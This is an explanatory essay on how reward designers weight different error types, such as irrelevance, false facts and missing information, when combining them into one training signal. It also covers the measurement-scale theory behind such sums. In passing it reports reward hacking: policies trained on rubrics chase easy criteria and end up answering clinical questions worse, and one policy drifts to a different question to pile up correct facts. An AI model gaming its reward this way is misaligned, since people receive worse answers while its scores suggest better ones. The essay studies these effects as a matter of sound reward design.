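# How to weight different kinds of model errors when combining them into one training signal

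## The weighted sum and what its weights mean

Language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then usually train them further by reinforcement learning. The model writes an output, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for producing outputs. The reward is the algorithm's only information about the quality of an output. If an answer gets a date wrong, skips half of the question and includes irrelevant trivia, the reward has to combine all three faults into one number, which requires some way of deciding how much each fault counts. The usual method is a weighted sum, which scores each type of error separately, multiplies each score by a weight, and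 adds the results.

### From one score to several

When a program can check the output, as with arithmetic or code that must pass tests, a reward is easy to compute. A long prose answer can't be checked this way, so developers commonly use a reward model, a second neural network that imitates human judgement. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the network learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design, in which the network computes one score for each whole answer and its training depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair.

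Two training algorithms come up throughout this subject, and both need the reward to be a single number. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward is still to come, and makes the policy's choices more likely when they lead to more reward than predicted. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no value model. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Outputs with above-average rewards then become more likely, and those with below-average rewards less likely.

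A single overall score makes it hard to learn from an answer that is partly right. Suppose a model is asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes and answers in two sentences. The first wrongly says that water takes longer to boil there, and the second correctly cites its lower boiling point as the reason. An overall reward model might score the answer −0.35. A false first sentence, a rambling second one or a missing explanation could all produce that score, and the algorithm can only make the whole answer somewhat less likely, including the correct sentence.

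The example comes from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the starting point for most later work on fine-grained rewards, which are built from separate scores for separate error types. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind had already trained separate reward models for separate attributes in 2022, but they merged the scores into one reward per output. Wu and colleagues also attached the scores to particular stretches of text. In their illustration, the boiling-water answer gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality at the end of the first sentence, +0.3 and +0.5 at the end of the second, and +0.3 for completeness at the end of the answer. The total of +0.9 is rather high for an answer that gets the question wrong, but the −0.5 is applied at the sentence that caused it.

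### Three error types and three weights

The main experiment used long-form question answering. The policy was T5-large, a small model by current standards, and its task was to answer an ambiguous factual question from a handful of Wikipedia passages. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers. They then had 15 crowd workers mark the errors in its answers to the remaining training and development questions, and trained one reward model for each of three error types:

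- Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, scored for each sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons). The score is +1 if the reward model finds no error and −1 if it finds one.
- Incorrect or unverifiable facts, scored for each sentence in the same way, with the passages as the standard of truth.
- Incomplete information, scored once for the whole answer. This reward model learned from pairs of answers, one of which covered more of the required material, and its output is a continuous number.

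The reward at each token (a word or piece of a word) is then

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score of error type $k$ for the $j$-th segment of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that error type. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)$ equals 1 only at the segment's last token, which is where the score arrives. The final term penalises drift. It grows as the trained policy gives its chosen token $a_t$ a higher probability than the starting model did in the same context $s_t$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Over a whole answer, with the weights that the paper uses by default, the formula comes to

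$$0.3\,(\text{relevant}-\text{irrelevant sub-sentences})+0.5\,(\text{true}-\text{false sentences})+0.3\,(\text{completeness})-\text{drift penalty}.$$

Wu and colleagues found the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 by trial. They fixed the factuality weight at 0.5, tried values between 0 and 0.5 for the other two, and kept a combination that let all three scores rise during training. This is a sensible way to get a training run that works, but it does not involve judging how bad a false sentence is compared with an irrelevant clause, and the paper gives no argument that the weights reflect such a judgment.

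The resulting policy did better than one trained on overall preferences from the same workers. In a human evaluation of 200 test questions, annotators preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. On completeness alone, they preferred its answers in 19.5% of cases and the other policy's in 9.5%. An overall score can also conceal an increase in one kind of error. Training on overall preferences raised the share of sentences judged factual by the factuality model from 74.9% to 78.1%, but the share of sub-sentences judged relevant by the relevance model fell from 51.3% to 48.2%. Human evaluators also found fewer factual errors and more irrelevance after this training.

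It is harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from separating the error types, because the fine-grained reward also located the errors. A second experiment in the paper suggests that locating errors helps considerably on its own. The task was to avoid toxic text, which is a single error type, and scoring each sentence gave a measured toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for scoring the whole output.

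### What happened when one weight changed

A developer can change one of the three weights and leave the others alone. Wu and colleagues trained the policy with relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, while keeping factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3.

| Relevance weight | Sub-sentences passing relevance | Sentences passing factuality | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
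| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

Relevance moved in the expected direction. But factuality changed by ten percentage points although its weight stayed the same, and answers were almost 50% longer at the lowest relevance weight than at the highest. Asked when the French joined the American Revolution, the policy with weight 0.4 described only the secret shipments of 1775 and the alliance of 1778. The policy with weight 0.3 added Britain's declaration of war, and the one with 0.2 also named the treaties behind French recognition.

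Wu and colleagues explain the link to factuality by how much the policy copies from the passages. A strong relevance score discourages background material, so the policy answers directly and copies less. More than 80% of the factual errors that the annotators marked were in direct answers rather than background. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Adding correct background sentences raises the share of true sentences even if the direct answer is as wrong as before, and the results in the table do not separate that effect from a real improvement in the answers.

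The figures also come from the same reward models that supplied the training signal, and those models often err. The relevance model agrees with human labels on 69.6% of sub-sentences and the factuality model on 77.8% of sentences. Wu and colleagues checked 30 sets of answers themselves and found the expected pattern in 24, which supports the direction of the effects more than their size.

Removing a reward model is equivalent to setting its weight to zero, and removing either the relevance or the factuality model changed the answers drastically. On the development questions, the policy trained with all three reward models passed relevance on 51.6% of sub-sentences and factuality on 82.5% of sentences, with an average answer length of 102. Without the relevance model, the average length rose to 179 and relevance fell to 24.9%, while the completeness score nearly tripled because the policy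 copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality model, the average length fell to 78 and relevance rose to 71.6%, the highest of any version, but only 64.0% of sentences passed as factual. One of these answers gave about $2 billion as the cost of raising the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, which is the passage's figure for the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Removing the completeness model had milder effects. The answers were slightly shorter and a little more relevant, but they left out some of the needed information.

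Lowering the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.2 raised factuality in one set of runs, but lowering it to zero in the other set reduced factuality from 82.5% to 77.1%. The paper does not discuss this discrepancy. The two sets used different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the discrepancy is a reason not to extrapolate from a small change in a weight to a large one.

### A weight as an exchange rate

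Once the scores are clearly defined, the weights have a definite meaning. If a sentence goes from passing the factuality check to failing it and nothing else changes, its score drops from +1 to −1. At a weight of 0.5, this lowers the reward by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The same change in the relevance of one sub-sentence, at a weight of 0.3, lowers the reward by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The combined reward therefore treats one false sentence as equal to about 1.7 irrelevant sub-sentences (1.0 / 0.6). A revision that corrects one false sentence but makes one sub-sentence irrelevant raises the reward by 0.4. If it makes two sub-sentences irrelevant, the reward falls by 0.2, and training discourages the correction.

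By this calculation, one false sentence counted as much as 1.25, 1.7 or 2.5 irrelevant sub-sentences, depending on the relevance weight. Wu and colleagues do not state these ratios, which are inferred from their weights and their scores of +1 and −1. The calculation leaves out the completeness score, the drift penalty and discounting (which makes a reward count for less towards choices made many tokens earlier).

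The rate also holds only for exchanging faults in text that is there anyway. Adding a sentence is a different transaction, because every new segment brings its own plus or minus. For a new sentence of two sub-sentences, the same simplified arithmetic gives these changes in the reward:

| New sentence | Relevance weight 0.4 | Relevance weight 0.3 | Relevance weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and relevant | +1.3 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
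| False but relevant | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| True but irrelevant | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| False and irrelevant | −1.3 | −1.1 | −0.9 |

At the default weights, a false but relevant sentence with one comma earns 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, while a true version earns 1.1. The policy does better to get the sentence right, but if it has no true version to offer, it earns slightly more on this count by including the false sentence than by leaving it out. The result also depends on punctuation. Without a comma, the false sentence has one relevant sub-sentence and earns −0.2, and with two commas it has three and earns +0.4. This is probably unintended, and it happens because relevance is scored in smaller units than facts.

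The bottom row is less certain than the others because of a labelling rule. Annotators looked for factual errors only in spans they had not already marked as irrelevant, and Wu and colleagues left sentences whose only error was one of relevance out of the factuality model's training. That model's scores for irrelevant text therefore depend largely on how it happens to generalise.

The table also helps explain why answers became shorter when the relevance weight rose, even though a higher weight increases the reward for every relevant sub-sentence. The relevance model flagged about half of all sub-sentences as irrelevant. At the default weights 51.3% passed, so the average sub-sentence scored 0.026 and contributed less than 0.01 to the reward. The text that is easiest to cut was relevant even less often. When the weight went from 0.4 to 0.3, answers grew by about 24 units of length while the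 share of relevant sub-sentences fell from 63.7% to 51.3%. If sub-sentences are of similar length throughout, only about an eighth of the extra text was relevant. A policy deciding whether to continue is thus mostly deciding whether to add material that the relevance model will reject, and a higher weight increases the penalty for each rejection. For a sentence that is true but irrelevant, the reward in the table falls from +0.1 to −0.3.

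The reward model's mistakes are biased in the same direction. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 sub-sentences where the relevance model disagreed with the human label. All 20 were background information, and the model rarely flagged a direct answer.

Reward model mistakes also change the exchange rate. A reward model that is often wrong penalizes good text as well as bad, so a real error lowers the expected reward by less than the nominal amount. If the mistakes fall evenly on both kinds of text, an irrelevant sub-sentence lowers the expected reward by about 0.24 instead of 0.6 at 69.6% accuracy, and a false sentence lowers it by about 0.56 instead of 1.0 at 77.8% accuracy. The rate between real errors becomes roughly 2.4 to 1. The assumption is crude, but the calculation shows that the nominal rate applies to the errors the reward models flag, which are not quite the same as the real errors.

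### The missing rate for completeness

No comparable figure exists for missing information. On paper completeness has the same weight as relevance, 0.3, but its score is not a count of +1s and −1s. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reused the settings of the 2023 experiment and listed them in full. For completeness they give a mean of −0.4468, a standard deviation of 8.3012, a bias of 0 and a scale of 0.3. The natural reading is that the software subtracts the mean from the reward model's raw output, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by 0.3:

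$$\text{completeness reward}=0.3\times\frac{\text{raw score}+0.4468}{8.3012}.$$

The weight of 0.3 is therefore the penalty for a drop of one standard deviation in the raw completeness score, measured across the answers in whatever sample produced those two constants. A false sentence, with a weight of 1.0, is penalized as much as a drop of about 3.3 standard deviations in completeness. We don't know how many missing facts that represents, and the number may differ from one answer to the next. Whether it makes sense to add a score of this kind to counted errors depends on the score's type of scale.

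Completeness also enters the sum only once per answer. An answer with ten sub-sentences can gain or lose up to 3.0 on relevance, while a change of one standard deviation in completeness moves the total by 0.3. Two terms with the same weight can therefore affect the total by very different amounts.

### Ratios, overall size and rates that vary

In a weighted sum, the exchange rates depend only on the ratios between the weights, so doubling all three weights leaves the rate of 1.7 to 1 unchanged. In the 2023 set-up, doubling them would still have an effect, because the drift penalty would stay the same size and restrain the policy only half as much relative to the scores. Under standard GRPO, doubling them has no effect, because the mean and standard deviation used to normalize each group's rewards double too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that GRPO compares several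 answers to the same question, so only their relative standing counts.

Not every combined reward has a constant rate. A later example of the same idea comes from Meta, where Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a reasoning model to give long factual answers. They report that rewarding factual precision alone made the model write much shorter answers with less detail, because stating one correct fact is far easier than stating fifty without a slip. With detail added to the reward, a model could still answer a different question from the one it got. Asked who Leon Wildes is, theirs replied that he is an immigration attorney and continued with a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward therefore has three terms:

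$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{answer better than the reference}).$$

$T$ is the number of factual claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number supported by evidence from a web search. The last term is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights are $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and a malformed output gets −1 regardless of its content.

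Here the penalty for a false claim depends on the other claims in the answer. In an answer with five claims, four of them true, one more false claim lowers the first term from 4/6 to 4/7, a loss of 0.095. In an answer with twenty claims, eighteen of them true, it lowers the term from 18/21 to 18/22, a loss of 0.039. The penalty is less than half as large in the longer answer, although no weight has changed. The logarithm has a similar effect on detail, because each further true claim adds less than the one before. A designer may well want both properties, but nobody could infer them from $\lambda$ and $\mu$.

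On six benchmarks, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues lowered the rate of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased detail by 23%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran the method on a smaller budget, training a small set of added parameters for 400 steps. It did not reproduce the joint gain, possibly because of the smaller budget. A first attempt at the rerun had left out the relevance term, and restoring it moved every factuality score on two sets of prompts by less than 0.02. The term supplied only about 0.03 of a mean reward near 0.3, which is too little to affect training much.

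### Rubrics

Most recent work replaces the fixed list of error types with a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. For a medical question the criteria might require that the answer advise emergency care, ask about other symptoms and avoid recommending a needless test. A language model acting as judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The standard formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives it, is

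$$R(x,y)=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i} w_i\,s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ applies to the answer and 0 if it does not. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The division by the sum of the positive weights makes a perfect answer worth 1 whatever the length of the rubric, and the clip replaces any result below 0 with 0. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation. Its alternative, implicit aggregation, hands the judge all the criteria with their importance and asks for one overall score, so that the exchange rates disappear into the judge. The explicit sum remains the default in late 2026, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), with equal weights wherever nobody has specified the importance of the criteria.

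*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that gives credit for every fault avoided and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The two formulas are mostly interchangeable, but they differ at the bottom of the range. Suppose a rubric has weights of 5 for the emergency advice, 2 for the question about symptoms and −3 for the needless test. An answer that recommends the test and does nothing right gets −3/7 under the standard formula, which clipping raises to 0. An empty answer also gets 0, so the standard formula doesn't penalize the fault in answers this poor. In the variant, the empty answer gets 3/10 for avoiding the test, and the bad answer gets 0.

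Where the reward is not clipped, the weights act directly as exchange rates. Meeting the first criterion is worth 2.5 times as much as meeting the second, and a needless test cancels three fifths of the credit for the emergency advice. The expected reward is the sum of the probabilities that the policy meets each criterion, each multiplied by that criterion's share of the total weight. Raising any of these probabilities by ten percentage points therefore adds a tenth of the criterion's share, whether the improvement takes difficult clinical reasoning or a stock phrase. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* says that each criterion "pays a fixed rate however hard it is to satisfy". Training therefore tends to favor the improvements that are easiest for the policy to make. With clinical rubrics, this has left a policy giving less appropriate answers than it did before training.

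### Three proposed bases for the weights

If a weight represents how much of one error we would accept to reduce another, whoever sets it needs a reason for choosing its value. Trying combinations until training runs smoothly doesn't provide one. Three kinds of reasons recur in proposals.

An error's weight could depend on how often the error occurs. In Wu and colleagues' data, 76% of the marked error spans were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% were factually wrong, while 75% of answers lacked some information. Factual errors were probably more common than the 24% suggests, because annotators did not check irrelevant spans for truth.

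Weighting by severity would set each weight by how bad one occurrence of the error is, however rare. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric method for training AI agents to use tools safely, has weights on two levels. Within a dimension such as tool use, it gives larger weights to criteria for high-impact behaviour, so calling the right tool or avoiding an unsafe argument dominates the dimension's score. The weights between dimensions, which range from 0 to 3, come instead from comparing training runs, much as the weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 did in 2023.

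The third ground is the judgement of stakeholders, the people who will use the answers or bear the consequences of errors in them. Wu and colleagues presented their three relevance weights partly as a way to serve both users who want short answers and users who want detailed ones, but they picked all three values themselves.

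## Scales: when scores for different errors can be added

A weight multiplies a score, and the score's units may be arbitrary. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for factuality on a scale from 0 to 1 and 2 for tone on a scale from 1 to 5, while answer B scores 0.6 and 3. With equal weights, B wins by 3.6 to 2.9. If the developer first converts tone to a scale from 0 to 1, the tone scores become 0.25 and 0.5, and A wins by 1.15 to 1.10, even though the judgments of both answers are the same.

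Severity grades, which translation reviewers commonly use, raise a similar problem. Suppose one text has a major error and another has three minor ones, and the reviewers have said only that a major error is worse than a minor one. If minor errors count 1 and major errors count 2, the text with three minor errors is worse, by 3 points to 2. If major errors count 5, the text with the major error is worse, by 5 points to 3. Both scorings are consistent with what the reviewers said.

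### Permitted rescalings

The usual classification of scales comes from a dispute in psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation. One member held that numerical laws of sensation were meaningless until someone defined what it meant to add sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can change and still serve their purpose.

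- An ordinal scale records only order, as the hardness scale for minerals does. Any change that preserves the order is permitted, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 2, 50.
- On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, but the unit and the zero are conventions. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the standard example. The permitted changes have the form $x'=ax+b$ with $a>0$.
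- A ratio scale has a true zero, and only the unit is a convention, as with length. The permitted changes have the form $x'=ax$. Stevens includes counts here, while Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give them a stricter class of their own because a count has no unit to choose.

A statement about measurements is called meaningful if no permitted change to the scales it uses can change whether it is true. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* traces this definition to Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, around 1960. In the example above, "B has the higher total" is not meaningful, because converting the tone scores was a permitted change and it reversed the result.

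Weights can repair this for some scales. With weights $w_F$ for factuality and $w_T$ for tone, A beats B when

$$w_F(F_A-F_B)+w_T(T_A-T_B)>0.$$

Adding a constant to every tone score makes no difference, because the constant cancels in $T_A-T_B$. Multiplying every tone score by 10 does make a difference, unless $w_T is divided by 10. A weight therefore has units, and "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the units of the scores are known. In the example, A wins if a point of tone is worth less than 0.3 points on the factuality scale, and B wins if it is worth more. For ordinal scores, adjusting the weight can't undo every permitted change, because such a change can widen the gap between 2 and 3 without changing the gap between 3 and 4.

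A constant added to every score cancels in a comparison of two answers only if both contain the same number of scores. Recoding Wu and colleagues' scores of +1 and −1 as 0 and −2 would keep the gap of 2, and so would keep the relative sizes of the penalties for different faults. But at their default weights, a new sentence with two relevant sub-sentences and a false claim would add −1.0 to the total instead of +0.1, and a faultless one would add 0 instead of 1.1. When answers differ in length, the zero point of a per-sentence score affects whether longer answers score higher or lower, so it has to be chosen as deliberately as a weight.

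### The scales of common reward scores

Yes/no checks are the easiest scores to add. They have only two values, so any coding can be converted into any other by changing the unit and zero, and adjusting the weight can always make up for the difference. The check records only whether the fault occurred, so the weight alone has to reflect how much the fault matters. A count of faults is a ratio-scale measure of how many there are, but it is a ratio-scale measure of harm only if each fault does the same amount of harm.

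Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal unless someone has shown that the steps are equal. Stevens thought that, strictly, means and standard deviations shouldn't be used on ordinal scales, but he didn't want to ban them, because they often give useful results and are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. Many statisticians consider even this too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply Stevens's scale types ignore both the early criticisms of them and later developments in data analysis. Treating the steps as equal seems more reasonable for summarising data than for training. If the step from 1 to 2 matters a great deal to readers and the step from 3 to 4 hardly at all, the reward still rises by the same amount for both, and the policy will learn whichever is easier.

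When a language model acts as judge, developers often use its confidence as a continuous score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* gives the usual formula for answer $i$ and criterion $k$:

$$D_{ik}=\log\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y_i,r_k)-\log\pi(\text{No}\mid x,y_i,r_k).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict, given the prompt $x$, the answer $y_i$ and the criterion $r_k$. These log-odds have a natural zero, where the judge assigns both verdicts equal probability. They measure the judge's confidence that the answer meets the criterion, not how well the answer meets it or how much the criterion matters. Converting them to probabilities preserves the order of answers on every criterion but can reverse the order of their totals. For example, an answer with log-odds of 12 and −1 on two criteria beats one with 3 and 3 by 11 to 6. In probabilities it loses, by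 about 1.27 to 1.91, because raising the log-odds above 3 adds less than 0.05 to the probability.

Reward models trained on preferences are the least transparent case. The usual model of the comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}.$$

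Adding any number $c(x)$ to the scores of all answers to prompt $x$ leaves every such probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and an answer that scores 2 on one prompt may be no better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Score differences between answers to the same prompt are fixed, but they measure how consistently people prefer one answer to the other. A difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. If annotators nearly always agree about which answer is more complete but often disagree about tone, completeness produces larger score differences than tone, even if everyone thinks tone matters more.

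The completeness score of Wu and colleagues is of this kind. It is added once per answer, so its constant affects all answers to the same prompt equally. The constant is therefore harmless when the score is added to counted errors, but the score is still measured in units of agreement.

The constant does matter if a formula treats high and low scores differently. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, trained one reward model on helpfulness comparisons and another on harmlessness comparisons. Before adding the scores, they doubled any harmlessness score $r$ below 0 and replaced any above 0 with $\ln(1+r)$, so that serious harm would count for more and further gains in an acceptable answer would count for less. Two answers with harmlessness scores of 1 and 3 differ by 0.69 after this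 transformation. Subtracting 4 from both original scores would fit the preference data equally well, but the transformed scores would then differ by 4.

The method nevertheless worked in their experiment with Gemma 2B, a small model. Excluding ties, a judge model favoured the new policy over one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. A single network produces the scores for all prompts, which may keep the constants from varying wildly, and the threshold of 0 came from a search over settings. Zero is therefore a usable threshold for those reward models, but it isn't an established boundary between acceptable and harmful answers, because another network trained on the same comparisons could have a different zero point.

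### Choices that would justify a sum

Choices between whole answers can supply what separate scores lack. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which derives a common scale for two attributes from nothing more than an ordering of their combinations. The attributes could be the number of false sentences in an answer and the number of missing facts. As Luce and Suppes present it, the ordering has to meet these conditions:

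- It is complete and transitive.
- Whether one level of an attribute is better than another does not depend on the level of the other attribute. This is called independence.
- If $(a,z)$ is as good as $(c,y)$, and $(c,x)$ is as good as $(b,z)$, then $(a,x)$ is as good as $(b,y)$. This is the Thomsen condition.
- No difference is infinitely large compared with another, and the levels are fine enough for exact matches to exist.

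There are then two functions, $\psi_A$ and $\psi_X$, such that $(a,x)$ is at least as good as $(b,y)$ exactly when

$$\psi_A(a)+\psi_X(x)\ge\psi_A(b)+\psi_X(y).$$

We can still add a different constant to each function, but if we multiply one by a factor, we must multiply the others by the same factor. The attributes therefore share a unit but have separate zeros, which is enough to compare two answers to the same prompt using a weighted sum.

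We get the shared unit by using one kind of error to mark off equal steps on the other. Suppose a reviewer considers an answer whose only errors are three missing facts as bad as one whose only error is a false sentence. We then ask how many missing facts alone would be as bad as three missing facts plus one false sentence. If the reviewer says five, going from three missing facts to five is as bad as going from none to three, because each step is as bad as adding one false sentence.

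The Thomsen condition ensures that such steps are consistent. A reviewer might judge three missing facts alone to be as bad as one false sentence alone, and one false sentence with five missing facts to be as bad as two false sentences with three missing facts. The condition then requires the reviewer to judge five missing facts alone exactly as bad as two false sentences alone. Someone who thinks a second false sentence ruins an otherwise complete answer but does little further harm to an incomplete one will probably reject that, and no sum can represent their view. With three or more attributes, the condition need not be tested separately because it follows from a suitably extended form of independence.

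Independence can fail in ordinary cases. A confident tone improves a correct answer but makes a wrong one more misleading, so the better tone depends on whether the answer is right. No way of scoring tone and correctness separately, and no choice of weights, will make the sum of the two scores rank answers in that order.

Rewards that accumulate over successive actions have a similar limit. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe an environment with two choices and two options for each, which allows four policies. If a reward that depends only on the current situation and action makes three of the policies equally good, it makes the fourth equally good too. A designer therefore can't use such a reward to make two deviations harmless individually but unacceptable together. The designer can still rank the three policies above the fourth by letting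 the three differ in value, for instance by penalising each deviation a little.

Passing all these tests would not justify adding raw counts, because the theory allows $\psi_X$ to be nonlinear. In the example, going from three missing facts to five was as bad as going from none to three. A fixed penalty per error also requires assuming that each additional error is as bad as the first.

### What remains without comparable scales

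Economists studied this problem with people in place of error types. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 how a society could combine its members' rankings of options, and Amartya Sen extended the result in 1970 to members whose satisfaction is measured on an interval scale. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, restate both results as theorems about rescaling, which apply directly to error scores. Suppose the ranking of two answers depends only on their own scores, an answer that is better on every error type ranks higher, and small changes in scores never cause jumps in the ranking. Suppose also that rescaling any one error type's scores independently of the others doesn't change the ranking. The only rules that meet all these conditions rank answers by one error type and ignore the others, which corresponds to a dictatorship by one person in the economic version.

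The reason is easy to see with two error types. Let A be better on factuality and B better on tone. By stretching and shifting the two scales separately, we can turn these four numbers into those of any other pair of answers that disagree in the same way, whether A's lead in factuality is tiny or enormous. A rule that ignores rescaling must give the same verdict in all these cases, so either factuality always wins or tone always does. (Calling every such case a tie doesn't work. Two answers could then both tie with a third although one of them is better on both counts.)

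Interval scores are no more useful here than ordinal ones. Two answers provide only two values on each scale, and changing a scale's unit and zero can reproduce any order-preserving change to two values. Roberts (2006) likewise notes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that differences become informative only with a third alternative, which the theorem's assumptions exclude from the comparison. Dividing each score by its standard deviation within a group of answers brings the other answers into the comparison, but the ranking of two answers may then depend on which others the policy produced.

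The result changes once scores on different scales can be compared in some way, and the kind of comparison possible determines the kind of rule. The table combines results from Roberts and from Blackorby and Bossert.

| What is comparable across error types | Rules that survive the permitted rescalings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | One error type decides |
| Differences only | Weighted sums |
| Levels only | Rules that follow one score, such as the lowest |
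| Differences and levels | Sums and the lowest score, among others |
| Levels relative to a shared true zero, in a shared unit | Also sums of powers, in which low scores can count for more |

Conjoint measurement makes differences in scores comparable across error types, but not the levels of those scores, so the rules available for combining them are weighted sums. Judging an answer by its lowest score requires comparable levels, even though it may seem to avoid choosing weights, because someone must be able to say that 0.4 for factuality is worse than 0.5 for tone.

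Even when both differences and levels of scores are comparable across error types, the rule for combining them has a limitation that matters for severe errors. In an example from Roberts, a rule that ranks scores of (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally must also rank (10, 10) and (6, 18) equally, because the differences from (10, 10) have only doubled. Such a rule can't require a larger gain in the higher score to offset each point lost from the lower score as the lower score gets worse. That requires a threshold or a true zero, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues' transformation assumes one.

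### Products and geometric means

If every score is positive and has a true zero, multiplying the scores avoids the problem of units. Changing the unit of one score multiplies every answer's product by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The same holds for the geometric mean and for weighted versions such as $F^{0.7}T^{0.3}$. A 1959 table reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists the arithmetic mean under interval scales and the geometric mean under ratio scales. Roberts's *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1996) gives a related result for merging several conflicting sets of comparisons between people into one. When the comparisons are on ratio scales, mild conditions lead to a weighted product.

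Suppose answer A has 2 false claims and 50 irrelevant ones per thousand words, and answer B has 4 and 30. If we add the two rates, B has the lower total, 34 against 52. But if we state false claims per hundred thousand words and keep irrelevant ones per thousand, A has the lower total, 250 against 430. If we multiply the rates instead of adding them, A has the lower score with either choice of units.

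Multiplying scores still sets exchange rates between errors, but they apply to proportional changes. Exponents serve as the weights, and when they are equal, halving the number of false claims makes up for doubling the number of irrelevant ones. Luce and Narens (1983) point out that taking logarithms turns a product into a sum that ranks outputs the same way. But the product and its logarithm are not interchangeable as rewards, because training optimizes the average reward. For example, a certain product of 0.25 is worse than an even chance of 0.04 or 0.5, which averages 0.27, but it is better if the reward is the logarithm.

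Multiplying scores doesn't help when a scale's zero is arbitrary. In the opening example, A and B tie at 1.8 (0.9 × 2 and 0.6 × 3), but putting tone on a scale from 0 to 1 changes the products to 0.225 and 0.30, so B scores higher. True zeros also cause trouble, because an answer with no false claims has an error product of 0 however much irrelevant material it contains. A geometric mean is therefore safer than a sum for quantities that have unrelated units and true zeros but are always positive, as some error rates are. For ratings and preference-trained scores, it only replaces one arbitrary result with another.

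### Comparability by convention

Training needs a number today, so a team can reasonably make the scales comparable by a stated convention. If it sets the worst level of every criterion to 0 and the best to 1, the sum is well defined. But with equal weights, this convention makes going from the worst tone to the best worth as much as going from an answer with nothing right to one with nothing wrong.

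Rescaling also makes the choice of endpoints part of the weighting. If the policy's answers only score between 2 and 4 for tone, the developer might map 2 to 0 and 4 to 1 instead. A then totals 0.9 and B totals 1.1, so B wins again. Swing weighting, which asks people how much each move from worst to best matters to them, at least makes this judgement explicit.

Using a convention to give criteria a common unit can also reduce accuracy. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* used correct labels to rescale each criterion's log-odds so that answers failing it averaged 0 and answers meeting it averaged 1. The scores were then summed to rank answers, and a ranking was right if it matched the number of criteria each answer really met. With Mistral-7B as the judge, rescaling lowered the share of answer groups ranked exactly right from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on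 another. Part of the reason is that some criteria had only a small gap between the two averages before rescaling, and dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's noise.

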